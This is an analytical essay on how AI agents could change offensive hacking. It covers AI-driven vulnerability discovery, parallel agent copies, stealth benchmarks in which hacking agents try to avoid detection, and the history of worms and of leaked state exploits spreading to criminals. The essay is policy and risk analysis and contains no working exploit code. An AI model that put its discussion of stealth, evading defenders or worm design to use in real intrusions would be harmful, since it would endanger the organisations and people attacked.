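The cost of the run that finds a flaw can understate the cost of finding it. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be, so anyone looking for such a flaw has to pay for the whole search. This search also produced several dozen other findings.

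Raising the token budget eventually brings smaller gains. On a set of hard mathematics problems, McFadyen and colleagues gained about 12 percentage points by raising the budget from one million tokens to ten million. On a software-engineering test, going from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. In the hacking puzzles, the software also helped the model by confirming when it had succeeded. Real attackers get only part of this help, since they can usually tell when a break-in works, but not whether anybody has noticed it.

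### One capable agent, many copies

Each additional human expert takes years to train, while another copy of an AI agent needs only more computing power. If an agent can get into 1% of the companies it tries, a thousand copies, each trying a different company, would get into about ten in the time one copy needs for a single attempt. Carlini and colleagues also ran copies in parallel, assigning them to different parts of the same program so that they wouldn't all find the same flaw.

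Copies are much less useful against one difficult target, because they share blind spots. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which repeated runs of a model on the same task all ended the same way 83% of the time. Independent runs would have done so about 60% of the time. A thousand copies are therefore a long way from a thousand experts with different backgrounds. On networks that remember what earlier visitors did, failed attempts can also spoil the later ones, and McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts helped least on tasks where the environment keeps such a memory. (They compared mathematics, medicine and programming tasks, so the result may not hold exactly for hacking.)

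Running more copies of a model should let attackers hit more victims at once before it lets them hit harder targets. The effect of extra copies can also be mistaken for an improvement in the model. Epoch AI found that serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Mythos Preview arrived. But Anthropic's programme also included up to $100 million in credits for using its models. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run enough copies.

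### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI does part of the work of improving AI, each of the other mechanisms could speed up. *MiMo-V2.6* describes AI agents that compare different solutions to the same task and help decide which ones the model should learn from. This grading takes up about 13% of the computing cost for the larger model. Xiaomi presents its training as a step towards "recursive self-improvement", in which models expand their own abilities through exploration and feedback. The grading is a real but more modest contribution by AI to the training of AI, and it does not show how much faster Xiaomi's researchers now work.

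A doubling time that keeps getting shorter would be a sign of faster research. AISI's estimate for hacking tasks fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, but larger budgets for reinforcement learning could also shorten the doubling time. AISI doesn't claim to know whether the even stronger models that followed belong to a new trend.

Experiments that take a fixed time could limit the acceleration. Suppose half of a research project's time goes to human work and half to waiting for experiments to finish running on computers. If AI does the human work ten times as fast, the whole project runs only 1.8 times as fast, and a doubling time of 4.7 months would shrink to about 2.6 months. Even if AI did the human work instantly, the project would run only twice as fast. Research could speed up more than this calculation suggests if AI reduces the computing each experiment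 needs, or chooses experiments better so that researchers need fewer, and it might do either.

### Slow feedback on stealth

Stealth is hard to learn by trial and error. An intruder who has gone three months without trouble may have escaped detection, or the defenders may be quietly watching to see what he does next, and he may never find out which. The length of an operation also slows learning. *Introducing SOLVE+*, from Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, notes that a complete operation can take an expert weeks or months. At three months per attempt, a learner would finish four attempts a year, while Xiaomi's model makes 25,000 for each update.

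A simulation can run much faster, but it has to simulate the defenders too. That is expensive, and an agent could easily learn to evade the simulated defenders without learning to evade a real security team.

There is some evidence that current agents are inconsistent at avoiding detection. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) used a panel of three language models to judge whether hacking agents had stayed unnoticed. No model both completed its task and stayed hidden more than 54% of the time. That rate might be enough for a criminal with hundreds of possible victims, but not for a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry. Developers can in principle train on anything they can score, so they might overcome this bottleneck by training agents on the panel's judgments. It is unclear how well those judgments predict success against human defenders.

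*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that agents struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to look for relevant information. Training has improved since then. Xiaomi's models got better not only at coding but also at web development, where a program can't simply mark the answer right or wrong. Sparse feedback therefore seems more likely to delay progress than to block it permanently.

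### Knowledge of a particular target

A model can learn in training how a common email server works, but not who approves payments at a particular building firm or which old machine its staff avoid restarting. It has to find these things out during the attack, and each search adds to the risk of triggering an alarm.

AI greatly shortens some of the work of learning about a target. An agent that gets into a mailbox can read in minutes what would take a person days. Companies also often run the same widely sold products, so some of what an attacker learns about one company's systems applies to others. But some information only becomes available with time. The fraudsters who targeted the building firm had to wait for the right invoice, and an AI agent would have had to wait for it too.

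Defenders can start with far more of this knowledge. The National Academies expect that AI could eventually monitor an organisation's systems continuously, using a shared, up-to-date picture of them. An intruder would have to assemble the same picture piece by piece, undetected. But a company that has lost track of its own machines can't give its defensive AI that picture, so the advantage is only potential.

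### Defenders with the same models

Defenders can make a long attack much less likely to succeed without blocking any step completely. If they reduce an intruder's success at each step of a 32-step attack from 98% to 95%, the chance of completing the attack falls from 52% to 19%. And when a software maker fixes a flaw and customers install the fix, every copy of the agent loses that way in at once.

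The National Academies argue that AI readily compresses attackers' work, such as finding flaws and writing convincing messages, into fewer and faster steps. Defence is harder to speed up because it involves checking alerts, coordinating teams and changing systems that people are using. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found, partly because Anthropic's own checking and reporting took time. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, after a period that could be tumultuous.

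Defenders' progress can therefore limit successful attacks even while the agents' underlying ability keeps rising. As defenses improve, an agent that could take over an average network one year may need to be considerably better to do it the next.

### From exercises to real operations

A model that does well on separate exercises may still be unable to run an operation. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that could write code or analyse a network but failed when they had to put such tasks in order, choose between branches or recover from their own errors. The benchmark therefore uses complete scenarios. The gap has been narrowing. By June 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 was completing 36.7% of the scenarios, up from 16.6% for Opus 4.8.

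Even complete attack scenarios omit some of the difficulties of a real intrusion. AISI's simulated networks are small and undefended, and the agent starts with access to them. METR's software tasks, as Ord pointed out, involve no other agents and put few limits on resources. In a real intrusion, a defender may cut off the attacker's access partway through, and a mistake can end the operation permanently.

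*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests now need active defenders, because models have outgrown the simpler settings. Such tests cost more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. But without them, evaluators can measure how reliable an agent is only when nobody is trying to make it fail. The table at the start of this section shows how much difference a few percentage points of reliability per step can make.

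## How attacks grew more sophisticated before AI, 1988 to 2010

The first major attack on the Internet was a student's experiment in 1988. A program built to wreck machinery in an Iranian uranium plant was discovered 22 years later. Some of the improvements in between took days and others took many years, so the 22-year gap is a poor guide to how quickly attacks advanced. The best-documented attacks of the period were worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer without human help. Most worms resemble an autonomous AI agent in that their creators have little control over the program once they release it.

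### The Morris worm

In October 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, began writing a computer worm to show how weak network security was. He released it on 2 November. According to the Second Circuit's judgment in *United States v. Morris* (1991), he gave the worm four ways into other computers, made it hard to detect, and launched it from a machine at MIT so that nobody would connect it with Cornell.

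Morris didn't want several copies of the worm on one machine, since they would slow it down and give the worm away, so each copy checked whether another was already there. But administrators could have faked the answer, so he had the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often copies would reach the same machines. The security researcher Steven Bellovin told Computerwoche that Morris "didn't do the arithmetic right on the exponential growth". Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* mentions a computer in Chicago that logged over 225 attempts in one night. If every attempt had reached the check, the one-in-seven rule would have left about 32 copies on that computer. Machines across the country slowed to a halt.

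Nobody knows how many machines the worm reached. *Computer Security* (Hoy, Brewer and colleagues, 1989), a US General Accounting Office report, traces the usual figure of 6,000 to an estimate that a tenth of MIT's machines were infected, which was then applied to the whole Internet. A Harvard researcher thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more likely and estimated the losses at between $100,000 and $10 million. Experts told the office that a slightly improved worm could have erased files, or stayed hidden for weeks while it altered them.

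The first big attack wasn't especially crude. Many of its techniques were fairly new, it ran without an operator, and Morris had thought about concealment. Its main weakness was that he couldn't test it realistically, because the internet, with 60,000 computers, was the only network that large. Spafford adds that by 2003, 15 years later, many of the worm's techniques seemed common in malicious code.

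### Code Red and its successors

Attacks improved much faster in the summer of 2001. On 18 June the security company eEye published a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. A worm that used the flaw appeared on 13 July, but it spread little because a programming error made all its copies try the same addresses. By 19 July somebody had corrected the error. The new version, Code Red, infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002, *Code-Red*). The paper cites an estimated cost of over $2.6 billion, including later strains.

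Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled the outbreak with the equation that describes many epidemics. If *a* is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, then

d*a*/d*t* = *K* · *a*(1 − *a*)

where *K* is the number of new victims that one infected machine finds per hour at the start. Growth is exponential until the worm starts to run out of victims. Code Red's *K* was about 1.8, which implies that it doubled every 23 minutes, though a later study gives 37. The faulty version had grown only linearly. One small repair, made within six days, turned a failure into an epidemic, much as a modest gain in reliability can make a long attack chain feasible.

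Code Red stopped spreading at midnight and started again on 1 August. Its *K* was then only 0.7, so the number of vulnerable servers had fallen to a little under 40% of what it had been. Many people had heeded the warning, but too few to stop the worm from spreading again. On 4 August an unrelated worm used the same flaw to install a back door, a hidden way in for later. On 18 September, 67 days after the broken version of Code Red, a worm called Nimda began spreading, apparently by at least five methods, including looking for those back doors.

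### The forecast of faster worms, and Slammer

Staniford and colleagues also argued that much faster worms were feasible. They expected some to infect most vulnerable machines within minutes or perhaps an hour, and the fastest to do so in tens of seconds, too quickly for people to respond. A draft of their paper was circulating by 24 May 2002, when the network engineer Sean Donelan recommended it in *Slightly Operational* (2002). The columnist Scott Bradner (2003) recalled that it met with some scepticism.

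Slammer began spreading eight months later, on 25 January 2003. The table draws on *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) and the same team's first report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003).

| | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Date of main outbreak | 19 July 2001 | 25 January 2003 |
| Age of the flaw | One month since publication | About six months since discovery |
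| Computers infected | Over 359,000 | At least 75,000 |
| Doubling time at the start | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Time to infect most of its victims | Under 14 hours | 10 minutes |
| Size of the program | About 4,000 bytes | 376 bytes |
| Deliberate harm | Flood of traffic aimed at the White House website | None |

A worm that starts on one machine reaches 75,000 after about 16 doublings, which would take less than two and a half minutes at Slammer's initial rate. In practice, Slammer slowed down because it clogged the networks it was using to spread. Airlines cancelled flights, cash machines failed, and an emergency call centre near Seattle lost its data-entry terminals. Many sites were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly every machine it could.

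Bradner judged the forecast "more than vindicated", and it was right about speed. Staniford and colleagues had mentioned faster searching as an obvious improvement, but they spent most of their effort on cleverer ways for copies of a worm to divide up the work. Slammer instead picked its targets at random, as Code Red had, and was fast because it was tiny and simple. Staniford and colleagues had also predicted slow worms that could take over ten million machines while looking like normal traffic. Slammer did not test that prediction, and a successful worm of that kind might never have become known.

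Slammer also suggests that damage does not always rise with skill. Moore and colleagues rate its unknown author as a decent but unremarkable programmer. The author borrowed much of the code from a published exploit and made three minor mistakes in the rest. Microsoft had issued a fix for the vulnerability months before. Worms had become more than a hundred times faster in 18 months, yet Slammer's author may well have been a weaker programmer than Morris.

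### Lipson's figure

A well-known chart in Lipson (2002), *Tracking and Tracing Cyber-Attacks*, presents this as a general law. The report came from the CERT Coordination Center, which the US Defense Department's research agency had founded in response to the Morris worm. Between 1980 and 2000, the chart's line for attack sophistication climbs from password guessing to tools that direct many computers at one victim, while the line for intruders' knowledge falls. Lipson attributes this to experts packaging their attacks into toolkits that a novice can run with a click of the mouse.

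The explanation is sensible, but the lines don't seem to be based on measurements. The vertical axis runs from "Low" to "High" without units, the chart is credited only to CERT, and Lipson describes no method. The chart is best read as the impression of people who had handled many incidents, which makes it decent evidence of the direction of change but not of its rate.

The number of incidents CERT counted rose from 6 in 1988 to 52,658 in 2001. Over roughly the same period the Internet grew from 60,000 computers to about 147 million, so incidents per computer rose only about 3.6-fold. Even this rise is doubtful because CERT opened in December 1988, so its first figure covers a month at most. If that figure is multiplied by 12 to estimate a full year, incidents per computer fell. Neither calculation measures how sophisticated the incidents were.

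Another problem with the knowledge line is that it tracks the average attacker. If 9,000 novices join 1,000 experts, average knowledge drops sharply, even though the experts know as much as before and the hardest attacks are no easier. For AI, it is more useful to measure the least knowledge someone needs to carry out a given attack. Toolkits do lower that minimum, and Slammer's borrowed exploit is a good example. But the chart also places self-replicating code and the use of known vulnerabilities near the bottom of its scale, and Slammer combined them two months after Lipson's report.

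### Why the worst-case worm did not follow

In 2004 Weaver and Paxson estimated that a worst-case worm attack on widely used Windows services could cause $50 billion in damage in the United States (Bekker, *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*, 2004). Bradner (2004) describes a worm that might reach 50 million computers and disable many of them. He notes that the estimate put the damage to home computers at zero, and that Staniford thought the true cost could be substantially larger. Donelan, in *Worst cast worm damage estimates* (2004), questioned how much damage a worm would add, since some people already rebuilt their Windows machines several times a year.

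No such worm appeared in the following years, and the most destructive later worms, in 2017, reused attack tools leaked from a state. Lack of skill can't be the whole explanation. In an announcement from the San Diego Supercomputer Center, Weaver said that a slightly larger Slammer could have erased the hard drives of the machines it infected. Slammer's author either didn't think of this or didn't want to do it.

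Motive probably explains more. A thief has no use for a computer that no longer works, and a student who wants to prove a point doesn't need to wipe anything. Some governments could have built the worst-case worm, but it would have been hard to keep out of their own economies, and the victim might have retaliated. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, by Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, classifies worms by likely attacker and payload as well as by how they spread. An attacker who builds a fast worm can still choose whether to make it destructive. Defences also improved when Microsoft released a major Windows update in August 2004 that turned on a firewall by default, which made many machines harder for a worm to reach.

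All of this is inference from something that didn't happen, so it deserves only moderate confidence. If motive was the main restraint, that restraint weakens as more people become capable. Suppose one capable person in 10,000 would release such a worm. If 1,000 people were capable, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one was willing. If 100,000 were capable, about ten would be willing. An AI agent that made the skill common could therefore remove the protection without changing anyone's motives.

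### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, discovered in the summer of 2010, was designed to damage the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. In the history *A Fierce Domain*, Morton calls it the most sophisticated malicious software found until then and links it to a covert American campaign called Olympic Games. It spread between Windows computers much as other worms did, using four zero-days, but did damage only where it found the equipment it targeted.

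Stuxnet's use of zero-days was the part of the attack most like ordinary hacking. Its builders also had to know which machines controlled the centrifuges, how those machines were set up, and what would harm the centrifuges without making the cause obvious. The security company Symantec later traced the development of an early version to 2005, about five years before Stuxnet's discovery, whereas Morris had needed about a month to develop his worm.

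Strategic attackers were active before 2010. *In Defense of Stuxnet* (Lewis, 2012) dates the use of cyber techniques for intelligence to the 1980s and cyberattacks by militaries to the 1990s. *Cyber Conflict After Stuxnet* (Segal) notes that people had long predicted that computer code could cause physical damage and had already shown it under controlled conditions. Patient state intruders were therefore at work in the same decade as the Morris worm, and much of the apparent progress from crude to strategic attackers was the public learning about activity that was already under way.

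The political scientist Jon Lindsay drew a deflationary lesson in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013). Many commentators believed that cyberattacks favour the weak, that offence is easier than defence, and that anonymity undermines deterrence. He argued that Stuxnet supports the opposite view:

1. Turning flaws in software into a weapon that has a chosen physical effect is complicated and full of technical and social uncertainty.
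2. Strong organisations cope with this better, so cyber weapons slightly increase their advantage over weak ones.
3. The same complexity gives defenders more of a chance than people generally assume.
4. Such attacks are most attractive when deterrence is working, because they offer an option short of open force.

Lucas Kello of Oxford, who had written of a "cyber revolution", disagreed with Lindsay in an exchange published as *A Cyber Disagreement*. Someone on Kello's side could accept that Stuxnet was expensive but argue that offence keeps the advantage if protecting every industrial plant costs far more than attacking one. Generalising from Stuxnet is also risky, because an attack on a guarded nuclear plant is close to the hardest case there is. The Slammer worm disrupted banks and airlines with hardly any organisation behind it. Lindsay's conclusion seems right for precise, concealed sabotage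 but much weaker for indiscriminate disruption.

Lindsay no longer presents Stuxnet as a separate event. The announcement of his later talk at the Hertie School in Berlin describes it as part of two decades of secret campaigns. On this view, the preparation took even longer than the work on the program itself, because the organisations behind it had spent years building experience and access.

### What carries over to AI agents

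Automation is the clearest parallel with AI attacks. Once an attack runs without people, human defenders can be too slow to stop it, and Moore and colleagues concluded after Slammer that only automatic defences could react in time. Code Red's successors also suggest how fast attackers improve when feedback is quick. Copies of Code Red all tried the same addresses, and because the worm could not repair itself, this error remained until a programmer corrected it six days later. An AI agent that noticed such an error might fix it within minutes.

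Slammer's speed depended on its small size of 376 bytes. An AI agent that carried its own model would spread far more slowly than Slammer did, and to fewer machines. The parameters of a large open-weight model can be 500 gigabytes, which would take more than an hour to send over a one-gigabit connection, and most office computers couldn't run the model. The agent could instead stay on one powerful computer and attack from there, or write a small conventional worm, though that worm would be no more adaptable than the old ones.

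The years of preparation behind Stuxnet are harder to convert into a timescale for AI. AI could greatly shorten the search for zero-days and the programming, but it would do less to speed up work that depends on access to the outside world, such as obtaining the details of a closed plant or testing the weapon on real centrifuges. If the five years had been three years of software work and two of gathering information and testing, a tenfold speed-up of the software work would still leave 2.3 years. Most companies are far easier to learn about than Natanz, so this kind of preparation would delay an agent attacking them much less.

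## How advanced attack tools spread from states to criminals

Stuxnet took years of preparation, but an attacker who obtains a finished tool can skip most of that work. Leaked and stolen exploits have often reached new users within weeks. Organisations that can build such tools and run careful operations with them take years to assemble, even with government funding. An AI model can be copied by anyone who has the file, as a leaked exploit can, but it also does some of the work of a skilled team.

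### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue is an exploit for a flaw in Windows' file-sharing software. The US National Security Agency (NSA) built it and, according to the Washington Post, used it for more than five years. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit along with other NSA tools. WannaCry, a worm that used EternalBlue to spread and locked victims' files for ransom, struck on 12 May and reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Another worm, NotPetya, used the same exploit on 27 June.

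The US and British governments attributed WannaCry to North Korea. Apart from the borrowed exploit, WannaCry was carelessly made. A researcher halted the outbreak on the first day by registering a web address he found in the code. The attackers had no reliable way to tell which victims had paid, and they collected only about $140,000.

NotPetya was much better planned. The same governments attributed it to Russian military intelligence. The attackers had broken into the maker of an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used, and delivered the worm through its updates. The security company ESET found a back door in an update from 14 April, the day of the leak, so the attackers probably didn't need the leaked exploit to break into the software maker. NotPetya destroyed data instead of holding it for ransom, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. It also spread well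 beyond Ukraine, to companies such as the shipping line Maersk, so the planning gave its makers little control over where it went.

Both groups had the exploit within weeks of the leak, but neither gained from it the patience or the access that made NotPetya so damaging. Microsoft had also released a fix before the leak, and any organisation that installed it in the 59 days between its release and WannaCry was safe from the exploit.

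Tools can also spread without a leak, because victims can study the tools used on their networks. Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using a variant of an NSA tool since March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers published the original. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tool after observing it in an attack.

### Mirai

Mirai, written in 2016, came from three young Americans in the business of running servers for the game *Minecraft*, not from a state. It took over cameras, home routers and similar devices by trying factory-set passwords, then used them together to flood websites with traffic. On 30 September one of the three posted the source code on a hacking forum, so that having it would no longer prove who had written it.

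Other people used Mirai almost at once. On 21 October a flood of traffic from devices infected with Mirai hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and cut off many users from Twitter, Netflix and other large sites for hours. On 27 November a British hacker trying to infect more devices with a modified version knocked about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers offline, apparently by accident.

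Publishing source code helps imitators more than publishing a finished program, because they can change the code. Most of the many later versions of Mirai kept its basic design and added new ways to infect devices. They were more effective but not much more strategic.

### Exploits from spyware makers

Governments that can't build advanced exploits can buy them. In 2023 Google was tracking more than 30 companies that sold exploits or surveillance tools to governments. Lecigne (2023) wrote in *Spyware vendors use 0-days and n-days against popular platforms* that these companies were arming governments that could not have developed such tools themselves. Security Affairs reported that Google attributed 35 of the 72 known zero-days used against its products since mid-2014 to spyware makers.

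These exploits spread beyond the paying customers. In September 2023 the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab reported that customers of one spyware maker were using an iPhone flaw. By November other attackers were using it against visitors to Mongolian government websites, and they ran further campaigns in February and July 2024, according to TechTarget. *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits* (Lecigne, 2024) linked the campaigns to APT29, a hacking group backed by the Russian government. Google had only "moderate confidence" in that link, according to Lawfare's *Using Exploits to Steal Exploits Is as Old as Time*, but the exploits were identical or strikingly similar to ones that the spyware makers Intellexa and NSO Group had used before.

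Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces a kit of 23 iPhone exploits through three users in less than a year. In February 2025, a customer of a surveillance company was using parts of it. That summer, suspected Russian spies used it against Ukrainians. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using the whole kit to steal cryptocurrency. Google could not establish how the kit had spread but suspected a market in second-hand exploits.

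The American military contractor L3Harris likely built the Coruna kit, according to *US military contractor likely built iPhone hacking tools used by Russian spies* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026). Peter Williams, a former manager at L3Harris, pleaded guilty in 2025 to selling eight exploit components to a Russian broker (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*). *Former Trenchant exec sold stolen code to Russian buyer even after learning* (Zetter) adds that he kept selling after he learned that a broker in South Korea was using one of the earlier tools. Court documents don't identify what he sold, so his case may be unrelated to Coruna, but it shows that one insider can leak tools that were kept secret for years.

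A second iPhone tool, DarkSword, spread even more widely. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword*, published on 18 March 2026, describes several spyware makers and suspected state groups using it from November 2025 against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. A version leaked onto the internet a week after the tool's discovery, and Schneier's *DarkSword Malware* (2026) reported in early May that attackers were using it more broadly. A co-founder of the security company iVerify, quoted by 9to5Mac, estimated that anyone could set up the leaked version "in a couple minutes to hours" with no expertise in iPhones.

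| Tool | How others got it | Next known attacks | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai | Author posted the code, 30 September 2016 | Dyn, 21 October; Deutsche Telekom, 27 November | 21 and 58 days |
| EternalBlue | Leak, 14 April 2017 | WannaCry, 12 May; NotPetya, 27 June | 28 and 74 days |
| iPhone exploit used by spyware customers | Unknown; flaw public in September 2023 | Suspected APT29, November 2023 | About two months |
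| Coruna | Unknown; first seen in February 2025 | Suspected Russian spies, summer 2025; criminals, end of 2025 | Roughly five and ten months |
| DarkSword | Leak, late March 2026 | Broader use by early May 2026 | Six weeks at most |

The delays are shortest for tools that somebody made public, and longer for those that seem to have passed privately from one group to another. But the table includes only tools that spread. States may own many others that have never spread, and a fair estimate of the average delay would have to count those too.

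Attack tools are also often less effective by the time they reach criminals. Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026) reports that Apple had fixed all the flaws Coruna exploits by the time Google saw the kit in use. But many people don't install updates. Up to a quarter of iPhones were still running the generation of Apple's software that DarkSword targets, according to CyberScoop's *DarkSword’s GitHub leak threatens to turn elite iPhone hacking into a tool*.

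DarkSword's users also differed in how well they used it. One group adapted it so clumsily that it could send a phone an exploit meant for a different software version. A Turkish spyware maker using the same tool avoided that mistake and took more care to hide its work.

### From a fix to the first attack

These cases could be unusual, but Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, publishes a general measure of how fast attackers use new flaws. This measure, called time-to-exploit, is the average time between the release of a fix and the first known attack, counting only flaws that attackers have used. An attack that comes before the fix counts as negative time, so the average can fall below zero.

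The figures below come from Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws* and from Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* and *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

| Period | Average time-to-exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
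| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

The drop in the average from 44 to 32 days probably reflects faster attacks, because the share of zero-days barely changed, at about 62%. In 2023 the share rose to 70%, which alone would have lowered the average. Suppose, for example, that attackers start using zero-days 10 days before the fix and known vulnerabilities 40 days after it. The average is 10 days with 60% zero-days and 5 days with 70%. If investigators then discover that the zero-day attacks had begun 20 days before the fix, the average falls to −2 days without any attacker having become faster.

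The underlying dates are also uncertain. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* explains that victims and software makers often don't disclose when an attack began, or give only the month or quarter. The figure for 2025 may still rise, because attackers have had little time to use flaws from late in that year, so the data doesn't yet include the slow cases.

A rival project, the Zero Day Clock, shows a much steeper fall in the time to exploit, from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.6 days in 2026. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, argues that this fall is mostly an artefact. The project defines its measure in two ways, ending either when attackers use a flaw or when an exploit becomes available. Few people systematically recorded attacks in 2018, and the dates in the public catalogue of flaws often differ from when the flaws became public. The project also lists 320 zero-days for 2024, while the database Jericho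 works on lists 89. Jericho has a commercial interest in that database, but the objection about definitions holds whichever count is right.

The most recent data are mixed. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) analysed 495 flaws that the security company VulnCheck added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. The median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. But the share attacked on or before the day of publication also fell, from 28.9% to 23.4%. About 200 newly published flaws came under attack within 31 days, much as in earlier periods, even though the number of published flaws had grown by 45% in six months.

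VulnCheck's median of 80 days and Mandiant's average of −7 can both be right. VulnCheck counts from a flaw's publication, while Mandiant counts from the fix. VulnCheck's list also includes many flaws in minor website add-ons, whereas Mandiant's earlier analyses covered a much smaller set of flaws (138 for 2023). A few attacks that began long before a fix can also lower an average without changing the median much.

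A more basic problem with using time-to-exploit to measure the spread of tools is that it records only the first attack, not how long other attackers take to follow. For a zero-day, the first attack usually comes from a skilled group that found or bought the flaw. For example, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before it was fixed in July 2025, and three more began exploiting it afterwards.

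AI is unlikely to explain much of the decline so far. Most of it came before 2025, and Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, does not consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches. AI could still push the figures down further.

### How long a zero-day lasts

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, examined more than 200 zero-days from 2002 to 2016 that a private research group had found and kept secret. Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017) reported that the group needed a median of 22 days to write a working exploit after finding a flaw, and that the flaw then stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years.

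A quarter of the zero-day flaws lasted less than 1.51 years and another quarter more than 9.5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017). If every flaw had the same constant chance of becoming publicly known, with an average life of 6.9 years, those two figures would be 2.0 and 9.6 years. The actual figures are fairly close to these, which suggests that a zero-day's age is little help in predicting how much longer it will last.

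A state can use an exploit for years before criminals get it, but once it leaks, they can get it very quickly. The NSA had EternalBlue for more than five years, and WannaCry used it 28 days after it leaked. AI may shorten the period of secrecy by helping other people find the same flaws. If discovery became three times as fast, the average life of a secret exploit would fall from 6.9 years to 2.3. That would hurt owners of secret exploits, including criminals, but more people would also find flaws they could use before anyone fixed them.

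The 22-day figure is for specialists, so it can't be used to estimate how long a beginner would take. It also covers only writing an exploit, which is a small part of a long operation.

### Why a cyber force takes years to build

In *No Shortcuts* (2022), the political scientist Max Smeets asks why so many states have announced military cyber commands while so few seem able to use them for disruptive attacks. He says a state needs people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisational structure, and that people matter most. A cyber force needs analysts, operators, system administrators, lawyers and managers as well as hackers, and they have to learn to work together. A state can buy an exploit or receive one from an ally, but it still has to adapt it to its own targets, test it and replace it when it stops working.

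Rebecca Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) reached a related conclusion and disputed the common claim that cyberspace inherently favours attackers. In her analysis, the balance depends on the value of an operation to each side minus its cost, and the cost depends mainly on the skill of the people and organisations that manage complicated technology. An unskilled organisation may therefore be unable to carry out an attack that a skilled one could carry out cheaply with the same software. Slayton estimated that Stuxnet cost its makers more than it cost the defenders.

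Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, from *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), helps explain who will adopt a new way of fighting first. According to the theory, this depends on how much each unit of the new technology costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers are expensive and require major organisational change, so few navies ever mastered them. Suicide bombing is cheap, but it requires a group to rethink how it recruits and fights. Long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it, while some newer ones did so quickly.

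By this reasoning, cheap attack tools should spread fastest among groups that already hack for a living or have no established practices to change. A large army may buy the same tools but take years to decide who is allowed to use them.

Smeets's argument applies less well to criminals, who can buy from one another much of what a state has to build. In 2025, 9% of Mandiant's investigations involved one group breaking in and handing its access to another, up from 4% in 2022. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours to 22 seconds, because the first group now often installs the second group's software immediately. A gang that is good only at extortion no longer needs to learn how to break in. These markets save ransomware gangs work because their attacks are much the same for every victim. They are less useful to a spy who needs a particular ministry's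 files and can't reveal that to a seller.

### Whether AI spreads like a tool or like an organisation

An open-weight model spreads as easily as EternalBlue did, and it should stay dangerous for longer. Microsoft's fix gradually made EternalBlue useless, but no update can disable a model that people have already downloaded. When one exploit stops working, a capable model can help write another. Unlike leaked code, it can also answer questions. The group that adapted DarkSword badly might have found its mistakes by asking a good model to check the work.

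A model can supply two of the five things on Smeets's list, exploits and tools, almost directly, and it can do part of the work of a third, people. If Slayton is right that skill is the main cost, this is a much bigger change than another leak, because most owners of leaked tools lacked the skill to do more with them. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones, so on this view the number of capable attackers could multiply within a year or two of a breakthrough rather than over a decade.

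On the opposite view, a model removes one bottleneck and leaves the others. Suppose a new military unit needs two months to obtain exploits, a year to arrange covert infrastructure and legal authority, and three years to train its operators. If it does all of this in parallel, it is ready after three years. If AI cuts the training to six months, the unit is ready after one year, when the infrastructure and legal authority are in place. A more skilful AI would not make it ready any sooner. The unit also has to learn to recognise when its model is wrong, which is difficult for people who could not do the work themselves.

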